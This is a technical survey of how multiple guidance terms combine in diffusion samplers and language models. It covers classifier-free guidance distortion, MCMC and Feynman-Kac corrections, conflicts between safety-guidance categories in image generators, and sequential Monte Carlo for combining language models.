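The average of the cubes is a look-ahead term, which accounts for how good the finished output can still become. With two drives, the exact look-ahead term is the average of a product, but adding the guidance terms replaces it with a product of averages. These are equal only if the drives' factors are uncorrelated across the clean pictures that xₜ could have come from. Yang and Fukumizu's correction for molecules accounts for this dependence between the factors.

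### What guidance samples from instead

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that DDPM and DDIM give different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither gives the tilted distribution. It also shows that, in the limit of small steps, the stochastic sampler (DDPM) alternates between a deterministic denoising step for the plain conditional distribution and a Langevin step towards a sharpened one. In the notation used here, Mirafzali and Marinescu give the sharpened distribution as proportional to p(xₜ | c)^(2w−1) / p(xₜ)^(2w−2). At SDXL's default weight of 7.5, the exponent on the conditional distribution is 14. The sampler takes only a small step towards the sharpened distribution before the noise level changes, so it never converges to it.

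For the deterministic sampler there is now an exact formula. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, proved that it produces the tilted distribution multiplied by

exp(−½ w(w − 1) × accumulated squared gap)

where the gap is the distance between the conditional and unconditional scores, and the accumulation runs along the whole path from noise to picture. The factor disappears at w = 1. At higher weights it reduces the probability of outputs whose paths pass through regions where the two scores disagree strongly. How likely an output is therefore depends on how the sampler reaches it, and the energies of the finished output don't contain that information.

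Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, with a condition that made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. At w = 9, the tilted distribution would put nearly 25% of samples on each of the four. In the experiment, the two outer points of the four almost disappeared, and the rarest of the four came up about a tenth as often as the most common. At w = 3, it came up 0.67 times as often. The scores were exact, and the formula predicted the measured frequencies to within about 2% in total, so the imbalance among the four points came from the sampler rather than from the condition, training error or chance.

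They then designed a schedule that moves guidance towards intermediate noise levels while keeping the total amount fixed. On the circle, a simpler version of it kept the ratio at 0.81 even at w = 9. With the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising a constant weight from 3 to 23 increased a measure of colour saturation from 0.21 to 0.47. With the schedule, saturation reached only 0.33, the same as in real photographs. The schedule helped diversity much less. Constant guidance at a weight of 3 scored 6.5 for variety among 16 images of one prompt. At a weight of 11, the score was 5.2 with constant guidance and 5.3 with the schedule. The schedule makes images produced with strong guidance look better, but it isn't designed to recover the tilted distribution.

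The loss of variety under strong guidance is called mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar outputs. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan et al., 2026) explains where the samples end up. It models the conditional distribution as several bell-shaped clusters and the unconditional one as a single broad bell curve, because unconditional generators tend to be cruder. In this model, guidance moves each cluster away from the unconditional mean by a factor of w, which exaggerates whatever makes the cluster distinctive. It also shifts probability towards the output the sampler would produce if the starting noise were exactly zero.

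Their formula can be applied to a one-dimensional example in which the conditional distribution has equal clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1). At w = 3, the tilted distribution has clusters at −9 and 9. In the right-hand cluster, half of the guided samples fall below about 8.1, and a long tail towards the centre puts 5% below 5.7. An exact sampler would put only about 5% below 7.4, so the inward skew comes from the guided sampler. The exaggeration from 3 to 9 comes mostly from the tilted distribution itself, so correcting the sampler would not remove it.

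Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the pull towards the zero-noise output has a limit, however large the weight. They tested whether raising the weight moves images towards that output on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, the share of images matching the zero-noise output grew, though some of the other type remained. The test is approximate because they removed only the coarse part of the noise, as starting from zero noise often gave broken images. The result is still a problem for anyone specifying goals separately, because a prompt that doesn't mention which way the subject faces can end up favouring one direction.

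No general account covers all these cases. Mirafzali and Marinescu's November 2026 survey describes results in which the distortion vanishes for high-dimensional mixtures with a moderate number of classes, and others in which it persists because the number of classes grows exponentially or the classes form a continuum. According to the survey, it is still an open problem which distribution guidance samples from in general and how far that distribution is from the tilted one.

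### Staying longer at each noise level

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the summed scores. At every noise level, the summed score is the exact score of the product of the noisy component distributions. When the noise is gone, this product is the one the designer wanted. The sampler can therefore run Langevin dynamics at each noise level until the samples fit that level's distribution, then move to the next.

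This technique is called annealed Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The intermediate distributions don't have to be noisy versions of the final one. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes them as design choices that lead the samples towards the target. In the example with two copies of N(0, 1), the distribution at noise variance t is N(0, (1 + t)/2), which becomes the intended N(0, 1/2) at t = 0.

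Du and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample a random momentum so that it explores more of the energy surface than it would with Langevin dynamics. Both methods make small errors because their steps have finite size. A Metropolis correction removes these errors by comparing the energy before and after each proposed move and sometimes rejecting the move. This correction requires an energy, but an ordinary diffusion network outputs only a score, so Du and colleagues trained a second kind of network that outputs an energy and computed the score from it.

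They ran two main experiments with images. In one, a classifier guided an unconditional generator towards a chosen category from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the other, they trained on cluttered CLEVR scenes like those described earlier, with one object's location as the condition, and then combined up to five locations. A scene counted as correct only if every object was in its place. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs.

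| Network and sampler | One cube | Three cubes | Five cubes | ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ordinary denoising | 70.8 | 66.3 | 57.4 | 18.6 |
| Score, Langevin | 75.0 | 71.8 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Score, Hamiltonian | 79.1 | 73.6 | 62.3 | 89.9 |
| Energy, ordinary denoising | 71.0 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 18.6 |
| Energy, Hamiltonian with correction | 91.6 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 94.6 |

The most striking result is on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 89.9% without any change to the generator or the classifier. Image quality changed far less. The mismatch between noise and products may not have caused the original failure, because the formula for this experiment has a guidance weight of 1, at which ordinary denoising would be correct if the classifier were exact. Much of the gain probably came from repairing the effects of an imperfect classifier.

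The cubes test composition more directly, and the results are mixed. Better sampling improved accuracy at every number of cubes, including one, where there is nothing to combine. With five cubes, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 72.7%. But the best sampler's accuracy fell by about a fifth between one cube and five, from 91.6% to 72.7%, and ordinary denoising lost almost exactly the same proportion. The 72.7% is still higher than the 64% expected if five cubes were placed independently, each with a 91.6% chance of success.

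The cube results show that the sampler, which Du and colleagues blamed for the error, causes a large part of it. The rest could come from learned scores that are inaccurate for crowded scenes, from sampling that is still incomplete, or from the formula itself, which is exact only under conditions such as the factorised conditionals of the previous section. The experiment can't separate these causes.

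Taking more denoising steps doesn't replace MCMC, because the extra steps only reduce the error in following a path that is itself wrong. In a two-dimensional test, Du and colleagues gave ordinary denoising enough extra steps to match the compute used by MCMC. The average log-likelihood of its samples under the true product improved from −6.5 to −2.9, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 2.4.

The better samplers can take five times as long as standard diffusion sampling, and using an energy network doubles the memory and computation because the program has to differentiate the network to get the score. Sjöberg and colleagues avoid the energy network by adding up the score along a path between two points to estimate their energy difference. The estimate depends somewhat on the path because a learned score is not exactly the gradient of any energy. Even so, their approximate correction improved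 ordinary score networks by about as much, in relative terms, as the exact correction improved energy networks. Designers can therefore use it with existing models, but it still needs the extra sampling steps.

### Correcting the weights of many samples

Another approach lets the samples follow the wrong path and keeps track of how wrong it is. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, generate a whole population of samples, or particles, at once. The method takes its name from the Feynman–Kac formula, which relates certain differential equations to averages over weighted random paths. It works as follows:

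1. Start with many particles of pure noise, all with equal weight.
2. Move each particle one step using the summed or guided score.
3. Raise or lower each particle's weight by an amount computed from the scores at its position.
4. From time to time, resample: copy heavy particles, delete light ones and make the weights equal again.

For a product of two drives with scores s₁ and s₂, a stochastic step that lowers the noise variance by δ changes the logarithm of the weight by

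δ s₁(xₜ) · s₂(xₜ)

The dot is the inner product, so particles gain weight where the two drives' scores point in similar directions and lose weight where they oppose each other, as the scores of safety terms against different harms sometimes do. For classifier-free guidance, the change is ½ δ w(w − 1) times the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional scores. Jiang and Ma's formula contains the same expression with the opposite sign, so the weights restore the kind of output that uncorrected guidance suppresses.

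For the two bell curves, the product s₁ · s₂ equals x²/(1 + t)². Particles far from the centre gain the most weight, which offsets the excessive inward pull and raises the final variance from 1/3 to exactly 1/2.

Applying the same algebra to a composition with a background distribution gives δ (s₁ − s_b) · (s₂ − s_b). If the two differences from the background are at right angles everywhere and at every noise level, as they are under factorised conditionals, the weights never change and ordinary denoising is correct. With more than two drives, the expression has one inner product for each pair, so ten drives have 45, and testing each drive on its own measures none of them.

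Skreta and colleagues tried the method on SDXL with eight prompts, each for two objects in different colours. An automatic checker scored the images for the right objects and colours, giving ordinary guidance 0.16 and the corrected version 0.27. The comparison is small, and the two methods used different guidance weights. Ordinary guidance used the default of 7.5, while Skreta and colleagues chose 5.5 for the corrected version because it gave the best visual quality. The corrected version also ran 64 particles to produce one picture.

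They needed a separate run for every picture because resampling filled the population with copies of a few heavily weighted particles, leaving the particles in a run nearly identical. In a second version, they shrank the changes in weight and resampled only during part of the process. This version produced about 16 distinct pictures from 1,024 particles and scored 0.28, slightly higher than the version without these changes, but it no longer applied the exact correction.

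The second application was designing molecules that bind to two proteins at once, using one distribution for each protein. Across 14 pairs of proteins, Skreta and colleagues multiplied the two predicted binding scores for each molecule, so a higher number means better binding to both. When both drives were stronger, the average was 75.5 with the correction and 68.1 without it. At the lowest strength, the correction made almost no difference. The improvement at the higher strength was moderate and came with some loss of variety, as a measure of diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The binding scores also varied widely from molecule to molecule.

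*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, October 2026) extends the method to almost any smooth function of the models' densities, with an optional reward. A designer can ask for outputs that are likely under one model and unlikely under another without subtracting energies, which can produce a result that isn't a distribution. One target in the paper is p₁/(1 + 100p₂). Where p₂ is tiny, the denominator is close to 1, so the penalty on the second model can't increase without limit the preference for outputs that are unlikely under both models. In a test with two overlapping bell curves and 100,000 particles for each model, the samples closely matched the exact answer.

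They then trained one model on handwritten 1s and 6s and another on 1s and 7s. When the target favoured the first model and penalised the second, the 6s received the highest weights, as intended. But the log weights differed by several thousand between the two models' particles. Even a gap of 1,000 gives one particle e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of another, so particles from one model held almost all the weight. A population weighted this way can't represent a distribution to which both models should contribute.

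Without an added reward, the target distribution favoured 1s, the digit that both models had learned. Mattar and Freedman tested the effect of adding a reward for resembling an upside-down 9. As they increased its strength, the picture with the highest weight switched from a 1 to a 6 at a particular threshold. They looked only at the top picture for each strength, so the underlying distribution may have shifted more gradually.

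A rough calculation shows why a few particles so often carry nearly all the weight. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with variance V, the effective size of a large population is about e⁻ⱽ times its actual size. That is 37% of the particles at V = 1 and about one in 22,000 at V = 10. Each of a picture's thousands of coordinates can add to V, as do stronger or more sharply conflicting drives. Frequent resampling keeps the weights even by copying particles, so variety is still lost. Mattar and Freedman call this an unsolved problem in high dimensions.

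There may be no fast remedy that always works. Mirafzali and Marinescu report a 2024 result by Gupta and colleagues on conditioning a diffusion model on noisy measurements of its output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a diffusion model can sample some distributions quickly, but no fast method can sample them, even approximately, once the samples must also fit the measurements. The result concerns specially constructed worst cases, and everyday pictures may be far easier to sample, but it rules out a general guarantee that a fast generator stays fast and correct after someone adds a condition.

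## What happens when an image generator is given several guidance terms at once?

Operators of image generators usually want to block several kinds of content, such as nudity, violence and hateful images. Each kind can have its own guidance term, so safety guidance shows what happens when separately specified drives act on the same picture. The terms can point in different directions, which adds to the difficulty caused by the sampling error described above.

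### Subtracting an unsafe direction

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced a method that much later work builds on. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise three times: without a prompt (ε₀), with the user's prompt (εₚ) and with a text describing what to avoid (εₛ). The sampler then uses

ε₀ + w [(εₚ − ε₀) − μ (εₛ − ε₀)]

The difference εₛ − ε₀ is the change that the unsafe text makes to the prediction, and subtracting it steers the picture away from that text. The factor μ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each element of the image. It is zero wherever εₚ exceeds εₛ by more than a set threshold, so harmless parts of the picture change less. Weaker settings also delay the subtraction until after the first steps to preserve the overall composition. The strongest setting has no delay, and its μ is close to 1 almost everywhere.

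The unsafe text was a single prompt of 20 keywords, including "hate", "nudity", "theft" and "cruelty", so extending the protection only required adding another keyword. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on I2P, a benchmark they built from 4,703 user prompts in seven categories of harm, generating ten images from each prompt. At the strongest setting, the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate fell from 39% to 9%. The classifiers' false positive rate was also about 9%, so many of the remaining cases may have been false alarms. Every test used the whole list, so the results don't show whether the keywords helped or hindered one another.

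### When more categories give less protection

In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) split the list by category. They took 500 prompts for sexual images and 500 for violent ones from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different unsafe texts. They checked the first set of images with a nudity detector and the second with a general harm classifier. The table shows the percentage of harmful images.

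| Guided away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

For sexual prompts, guidance away from sexual content nearly eliminated the harmful images, but guidance away from all seven harm categories at once left almost half of them. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to guidance directions that partly cancel when combined. They also describe a second failure, in which steering away from one harm moves the image towards another. For example, guidance away from hate raised the share of sexual images from 67.2% to 72.4%.

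The evidence for cancellation is much stronger than the evidence that hate guidance increases the harmful share. Cancellation also appeared with two other keyword lists, with the newer generator Stable Diffusion 3, and with SAFREE, a method that removes harmful components from the numerical encoding of the prompt. With SAFREE, guidance away from sexual content cut the harmful share to 32.6%, while using all seven categories left it at 63.0%. With 500 prompts per condition, the 5-point increase from hate guidance is less than twice its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. The increase almost vanished with a more detailed keyword list, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the harmful share fell slightly.

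These experiments joined the keywords into one text, from which the network made one prediction, rather than adding seven vectors together. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the network processes a long list, so Xiang and colleagues computed each category's direction separately and compared it with the combined one. Some categories' directions pointed opposite ways, and the relationships between directions changed during denoising. On sexual prompts, the combined direction was only weakly aligned with the sexual category's own direction.

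### Two short vectors

Simple arithmetic shows how both failures can arise. Suppose the direction away from harm A is a = (1, 0) and the direction away from harm B is b = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6.

On its own, the vector a pushes away from harm A with strength 1. The sum a + b = (0.4, 0.8) pushes away from each harm with a strength of only 0.4. Averaging the directions instead halves this to 0.2. If the designer doubles b because harm B seems more serious, the sum becomes (−0.2, 1.6). This vector is longer than a or b, but its component along a is −0.2, so it pushes the picture towards harm A.

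When two guidance vectors a and b are added, the strength of the sum along a is |a| + |b| cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Testing a and b separately doesn't measure this angle, which also changes from one denoising step to the next.

### Choosing one category at a time

As a remedy, *When Safety Collides* uses only one category's direction at each step. The program computes all seven directions, compares each with the direction of the user's prompt, and subtracts the one with the highest cosine similarity. It chooses again at every step, so the category can change as the picture develops.

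On all 3,443 prompts taken from T2VSafetyBench, this reduced the harmful share from 25.2% with the original safety guidance to 9.8%. On I2P the reduction was smaller, from 12.7% to 10.2%. Image quality on harmless prompts barely changed, but generation took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0, since each category adds about one second. Some of the gain on T2VSafetyBench may reflect poorly chosen keywords in the original list, because replacing them with synonyms cut the harmful share to 14.8% without any selection.

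Selecting the category in advance was less reliable. When GPT-4o classified each prompt before generation, the harmful share fell to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on the Unsafe Diffusion benchmark. Xiang and colleagues blame ambiguous prompts and the fixed category. But *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that when the right category was known, steering with only that category typically suppressed unsafe images the most, while weighting all categories equally had a more moderate effect.

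The weakness of choosing one category is clearest when a picture contains two harms. In the vector example, choosing a gives full protection against harm A but makes harm B worse, because a has a component of −0.6 along b. The program could alternate between a and b, but if it uses each half the time, the average push per step is (0.2, 0.4), the same as averaging the two directions. Selection therefore helps when one harm dominates but has no advantage over averaging when both are equally present.

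Xiang and colleagues did not separately test prompts that ask for two harms. Similarly, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically studied safety steering in language models for prompts with several harms at once.

### Giving each harm its own part of the picture

Two harms often occupy different parts of a picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses this to treat both in the same step. The method divides each harm into narrower types, such as blood and weapons within violence, and pairs each type with a safe alternative. Once the prompt's direction is close enough to a harm's direction, the network's attention maps show where each type is appearing. The method assigns each location to the type that matches it best and steers only that location towards that type's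 safe alternative. It still sums the guidance terms, but they can't directly cancel because no two act on the same location. This resembles the separate groups of coordinates in Bradley and colleagues' theorem, although neighbouring regions of a real picture are not independent. Two harms in the same place, such as wounds on a naked body, still compete for that location.

Kil and colleagues compared blocking one category at a time with blocking all seven together, using 60 I2P prompts per category. Their safety rate counts an image as a success if a vision-language model judges it safe or only partly unsafe. Images that have lost the requested content count as failures, so a generator can't get a perfect score by producing meaningless noise. Their own method averaged 73.6% when blocking one category at a time and 73.1% when blocking all seven. SAFREE dropped from 54.5% to 41.9%, largely because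 more images lost their content.

By contrast, Safe Latent Diffusion improved from 39.5% to 44.3% when it blocked all seven categories. Its score fell from 86.7% to 78.3% on sexual prompts, consistent with the earlier results, but rose from 5.0% to 23.3% on self-harm prompts. A likely explanation is that a strong direction aimed at one category can ruin the image, so diluting it raises the score. Combining categories weakens some directions, and whether that counts as a failure depends partly on whether the measure penalises ruined images.

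### Measuring disagreement between gradients

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) study the problem more generally in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*. Flow models are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity that carries noise to finished samples. One way to guide a flow model with little computation is to predict the finished sample from the current noisy one, compute the gradient of each reward at that prediction, and add the gradients. This replaces the average in the look-ahead term with a single prediction.

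The paper gives an upper bound on the resulting error. One part comes from using a single prediction, and shrinks when the rewards are smooth or the sample is nearly finished. Another comes from ignoring how the new target changes the pairing of starting noise with finished samples. The part that concerns disagreement is proportional to

G(G − 1) × accumulated average of (1 − cos φ)

where G is the number of rewards and φ is the angle between two of their gradients. If the average angle stays the same, going from two rewards to seven multiplies this part by 21.

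The reasoning starts from the length lost when vectors do not line up. For two gradients g₁ and g₂,

(|g₁| + |g₂|)² − |g₁ + g₂|² = 2 |g₁| |g₂| (1 − cos φ)

For a and b above, the shortfall is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. The proof treats all of this as error because it assumes that correct guidance would have the same length as if all the gradients pointed the same way. That can't be right in general, because if two rewards concern independent features, their gradients are at right angles and adding them is correct, yet the formula gives a shortfall of 2|g₁||g₂|. So disagreement is better treated as a warning sign than as a direct measure of error.

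Summing rewards can still cause problems when a reward has several peaks. Yu and colleagues give an example with two rewards that each have two peaks, one of which they share. The best outputs lie at the shared peak, but the summed reward also has a false peak between the other two, where the gradients cancel although neither reward is at its maximum. Samples drift toward this false peak and become outputs that the base model would rarely produce.

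Their remedy computes a conflict score, which is 1 minus the average cosine between pairs of gradients. When the score is low, the sampler adds the gradients as usual. As the score rises, it shifts from that sum toward the gradient of a second network's prediction. This network is trained to predict the finished sample's total reward from the current noisy sample. To save computation, it is trained only on samples with high conflict scores.

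In a two-dimensional test with clusters of points and two classifiers as rewards, the correction mattered only when the gradients conflicted. It then raised the share of samples within two standard deviations of a correct cluster centre from 71.7% with plain addition to 93.8%. About 86% of exact samples from two-dimensional bell curves would fall within that distance, so the corrected samples were probably too tightly concentrated.

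Yu and colleagues next tested planning a path through a maze, with a base model trained on collision-free routes. The table shows how often the path reached its goal after they added pairs of new requirements. The middle column is for PCGrad, an older technique that removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes another.

| New requirements | Plain sum | PCGrad | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
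| Two fixed obstacles | 16% | 27% | 79% |
| Two goals | 23% | 32% | 72% |
| Two moving obstacles | 42% | 46% | 61% |
| One fixed, one moving | 12% | 18% | 36% |

In the vector example, PCGrad would raise the strength along both a and b from 0.4 to 0.64. However, it only changes the gradients at the predicted finish and cannot detect a misleading prediction. A method that resamples a population of candidates reached the goal every time in the maze, but it took about three times as long as the learned correction and violated more of the new requirements in three of the four settings.

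Yu and colleagues edited photographs of faces using pairs of descriptions such as "sad" and "curly hair". The correction raised a score for preserving the person's identity from 0.54 to 0.68. Two of the three measures of agreement with the descriptions hardly changed, and the third rose from 0.53 to 0.60, so the main benefit was less damage to the face. One of the pairs was "sad" and "happy". It isn't obvious what a correct result would look like for that pair, and no sampler could resolve that problem alone.

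### A list of nine celebrities

Tan and colleagues use an existing vision model in their safety energy and report much better results with several targets. They tested prompts for ten celebrities while blocking two, four or nine of them at once. The blocked celebrities remained suppressed as more were added, and the others still appeared normally.

Several differences from the earlier experiments could explain this. The program acts only when the vision model assigns a probability above 50% to a forbidden concept being present, so terms for absent targets usually do nothing. The whole list also shares one energy term, the logarithm of the average of the exponentiated matching scores, which weights each phrase's gradient in proportion to the exponential of its score. If the list has two phrases and one scores 5 units higher, that phrase gets more than 99% of the weight, so the shared term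 works much like choosing one category at a time.

The test was also easier because each prompt named only one celebrity. If two forbidden people appeared together with equal scores, each would get half the weight, and their gradients could cancel just as a and b do. The results show that a long list can work when its entries rarely apply together, which is weaker than showing that the terms add reliably. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports a similar success in a language model, using a related formula to combine 14 separately trained safety constraints. The harmful share averaged 4.7% with one constraint and was 0.9% with all 14.

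### The cost to modularity

All these remedies make the drives less independent because they use information about the other terms. Choosing one category per step needs no retraining, and adding an eighth category leaves the first seven directions unchanged. But the method may now choose the new category on a prompt where it used to choose another, so the designer has to repeat the old tests. Dividing the picture has the same problem, since locations previously assigned to an existing harm can be reassigned to a new one.

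Even the celebrity list is not fully modular. The formula averages over all forbidden phrases, so extending the list from one person to nine divides the vision model's odds for a single match by nine if none of the new phrases match. A weak match that would have triggered the guidance with one person listed may fall below the threshold with nine.

The learned correction is the least modular of these methods. Its network is trained on the sum of a particular set of rewards, so changing one reward means retraining the network, which took about ten minutes for the mazes. Designers can still write each reward separately, but someone has to combine them all before training.

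## Do energies add when a language model writes one token at a time?

An image generator can revise the whole picture at every denoising step, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does not revise earlier ones. Energies add exactly for the next token but not over whole texts, because a good choice of token also depends on how well the text that follows can satisfy all the drives together.

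### Adding logits

At each position, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives the next-token probabilities:

p(v | c) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Here c is the text so far, v is a candidate token and z(v) is its logit, which is a negative energy for that single token. Adding two models' logits multiplies their next-token probabilities, up to renormalisation. If one model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the combined model writes "yes" 73% of the time.

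Several older methods steer text in this way. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would have some attribute, and multiplied each candidate token's probability by that prediction. DExperts (2021) added the logits of a small model trained on desirable text and subtracted those of another trained on undesirable text. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance to language models, which Pfrommer and colleagues mention as one of its several uses beyond diffusion. Dekoninck and colleagues' language model arithmetic (2024) lets a designer combine several models and classifiers in a formula.

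### The missing look-ahead term

Suppose two experts each write a text of two tokens. The first token is A or B, and both experts give each option a probability of 0.5. The second token is X or Y. After A, the first expert gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1, while the second gives X 0.1 and Y 0.9. After B, both experts give X and Y 0.5 each.

| Text | First expert | Second expert | Whole-text product | Token-by-token product |
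|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13% | 25% |
| AY | 0.05 | 0.45 | 13% | 25% |
| BX | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37% | 25% |
| BY | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37% | 25% |

The whole-text product starts with A 26% of the time. The token-by-token product starts with A 50% of the time, because the experts assign the same probabilities to the first token, and the differences between them after A don't yet affect the choice.

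To find the missing factor, let r be any way of finishing the text after c and v. Each expert's probability for the whole text splits into pᵢ(c) pᵢ(v | c) pᵢ(r | cv). Multiplying the two experts' probabilities and summing over all endings r gives the correct rule for the next token:

P(v | c) ∝ p₁(v | c) p₂(v | c) × L(cv)

L(cv) = Σᵣ p₁(r | cv) p₂(r | cv)

The factors pᵢ(c) cancel because they are the same for every candidate v. The look-ahead term L is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after A and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 after B, which gives A its 26% share. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) derives the same factor for any number of distributions. In Hinton's picture of experts that generate independently and keep only matching outputs, L(cv) is the probability that the two experts write the same ending.

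Adding logits is exact only if L is the same for every candidate token. That holds when each expert treats every position independently, and *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) restricts position-by-position products to this case. Language models don't treat positions independently, which is largely why they are useful.

Averaging the logits instead of adding them reduces the error but does not remove it. With a weight of ½ on each expert, L becomes the sum of the square roots of the products, which is 0.6 after A and 1 after B. The correct share of texts starting with A is then 37.5%, but the token-by-token rule still gives 50%. Whenever the weights add up to one, L equals 1 if the experts agree completely about what follows and is smaller if they disagree. Averaging the logits therefore leaves out a penalty on later disagreement between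 the experts. For example, the opening "To be honest" may suit both a drive for frankness and a drive for kindness, but lead to sentences that suit only one of them.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two kinds of product on real text. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-by-token product, then scored each one under both products. As a check, they also scored the completions under the combined prompt "My favorite physicist and author is".

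The whole-text scores correlated at 0.958 with this check, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words like "a" and "my" are fairly likely openings under both prompts, so they get high probability at the first step, even though few of their endings are likely under both. The gap is very large, but this is one pair of prompts, and the joint prompt is only a stand-in for the right answer.

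The gap was smaller on tasks with a measurable score. Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the same model on 100 problems per task. They approximated the whole-text product, with half the weight on each prompt. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, sorted words alphabetically, the better prompt alone and the token-by-token product both scored 26.2%, while the whole-text product scored 28.5%. All of the improvement came from the correction, though the 95% intervals for the two products overlap slightly.

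Even a well-approximated product can do worse than its better component. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | First prompt | Second prompt | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, word sorting | 37.1 | 35.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama, database queries | 36.8 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| Phi, school mathematics | 15.4 | 5.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 66.8 | 84.8 | 77.2 |
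| Llama, multiple choice | 45.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 |

Chan and colleagues suggest that a product helps most when both prompts do moderately well on the same problems, because it can concentrate on the answers they share. When one prompt is much better, weighting them equally tends to worsen the result. Phi's mathematics score is an exception, perhaps because its two prompts led to different mistakes.

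### Writing many drafts at once

Chan and colleagues approximated the whole-text product with sequential Monte Carlo, an older family of methods that includes the Feynman–Kac correctors for diffusion models. The particles are unfinished drafts, which the program extends using the token-by-token product. At every step, it multiplies each draft's weight by the sum of the products over all possible next tokens, taken before renormalisation. It resamples the drafts when their weights become too uneven.

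In the two-token example, the total at the first step is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for every draft. At the second step it is 0.18 for drafts that began with A and 0.50 for those that began with B. Half the drafts begin with A, but they end up with 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or 26%, of the weight, which is the correct share.

The correction comes only when the disagreement appears, which in a long answer may be hundreds of tokens after the choice that caused it. By then the program may have deleted all the drafts with a better opening. Adding drafts helps, but Chan and colleagues cite a result that, for simple reweighting without copying, the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the distribution that produces them and the target. Strongly conflicting drives make that divergence large.

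The extra time is manageable for short outputs. When Llama wrote structured data in the JSON format, one output took 0.33 seconds normally, 1.9 with token-by-token combination, 4.6 with ten drafts and 19.5 with 75. The quality of the approximation levelled off at around 10 to 25 drafts. Models that split text into tokens differently are much harder to combine, because their logits don't refer to the same tokens. Chan and colleagues converted such models to probabilities over single bytes, and ten drafts then took between 76 and 155 seconds.

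Hard rules need the same correction. Programs often enforce a format by forbidding, at each position, every token that would break it. This guarantees valid output, but it doesn't sample from the model's distribution over valid texts, because it ignores how likely the model is to finish the text validly after each allowed token.

### Learning to look ahead

A program can also estimate the look-ahead term directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from a base model p₀ and a function φ that scores finished texts, such as the exponential of a reward. The target is p₀(x) φ(x), renormalised. The ideal look-ahead function, or twist, is

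ψ(c) = the average of φ over all the ways p₀ might finish the text c

Sampling each token in proportion to p₀(v | c) ψ(cv) would then draw exactly from the target. Nobody can compute ψ exactly for a real model, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses this network to reweight drafts as soon as problems become predictable.

A poor twist makes the sampler inefficient but does not change its target, because the last step uses φ itself. With enough drafts, the results still approach the correct distribution. Methods such as FUDGE use a learned prediction without this final correction, so any error in the prediction distorts the distribution of the generated text.

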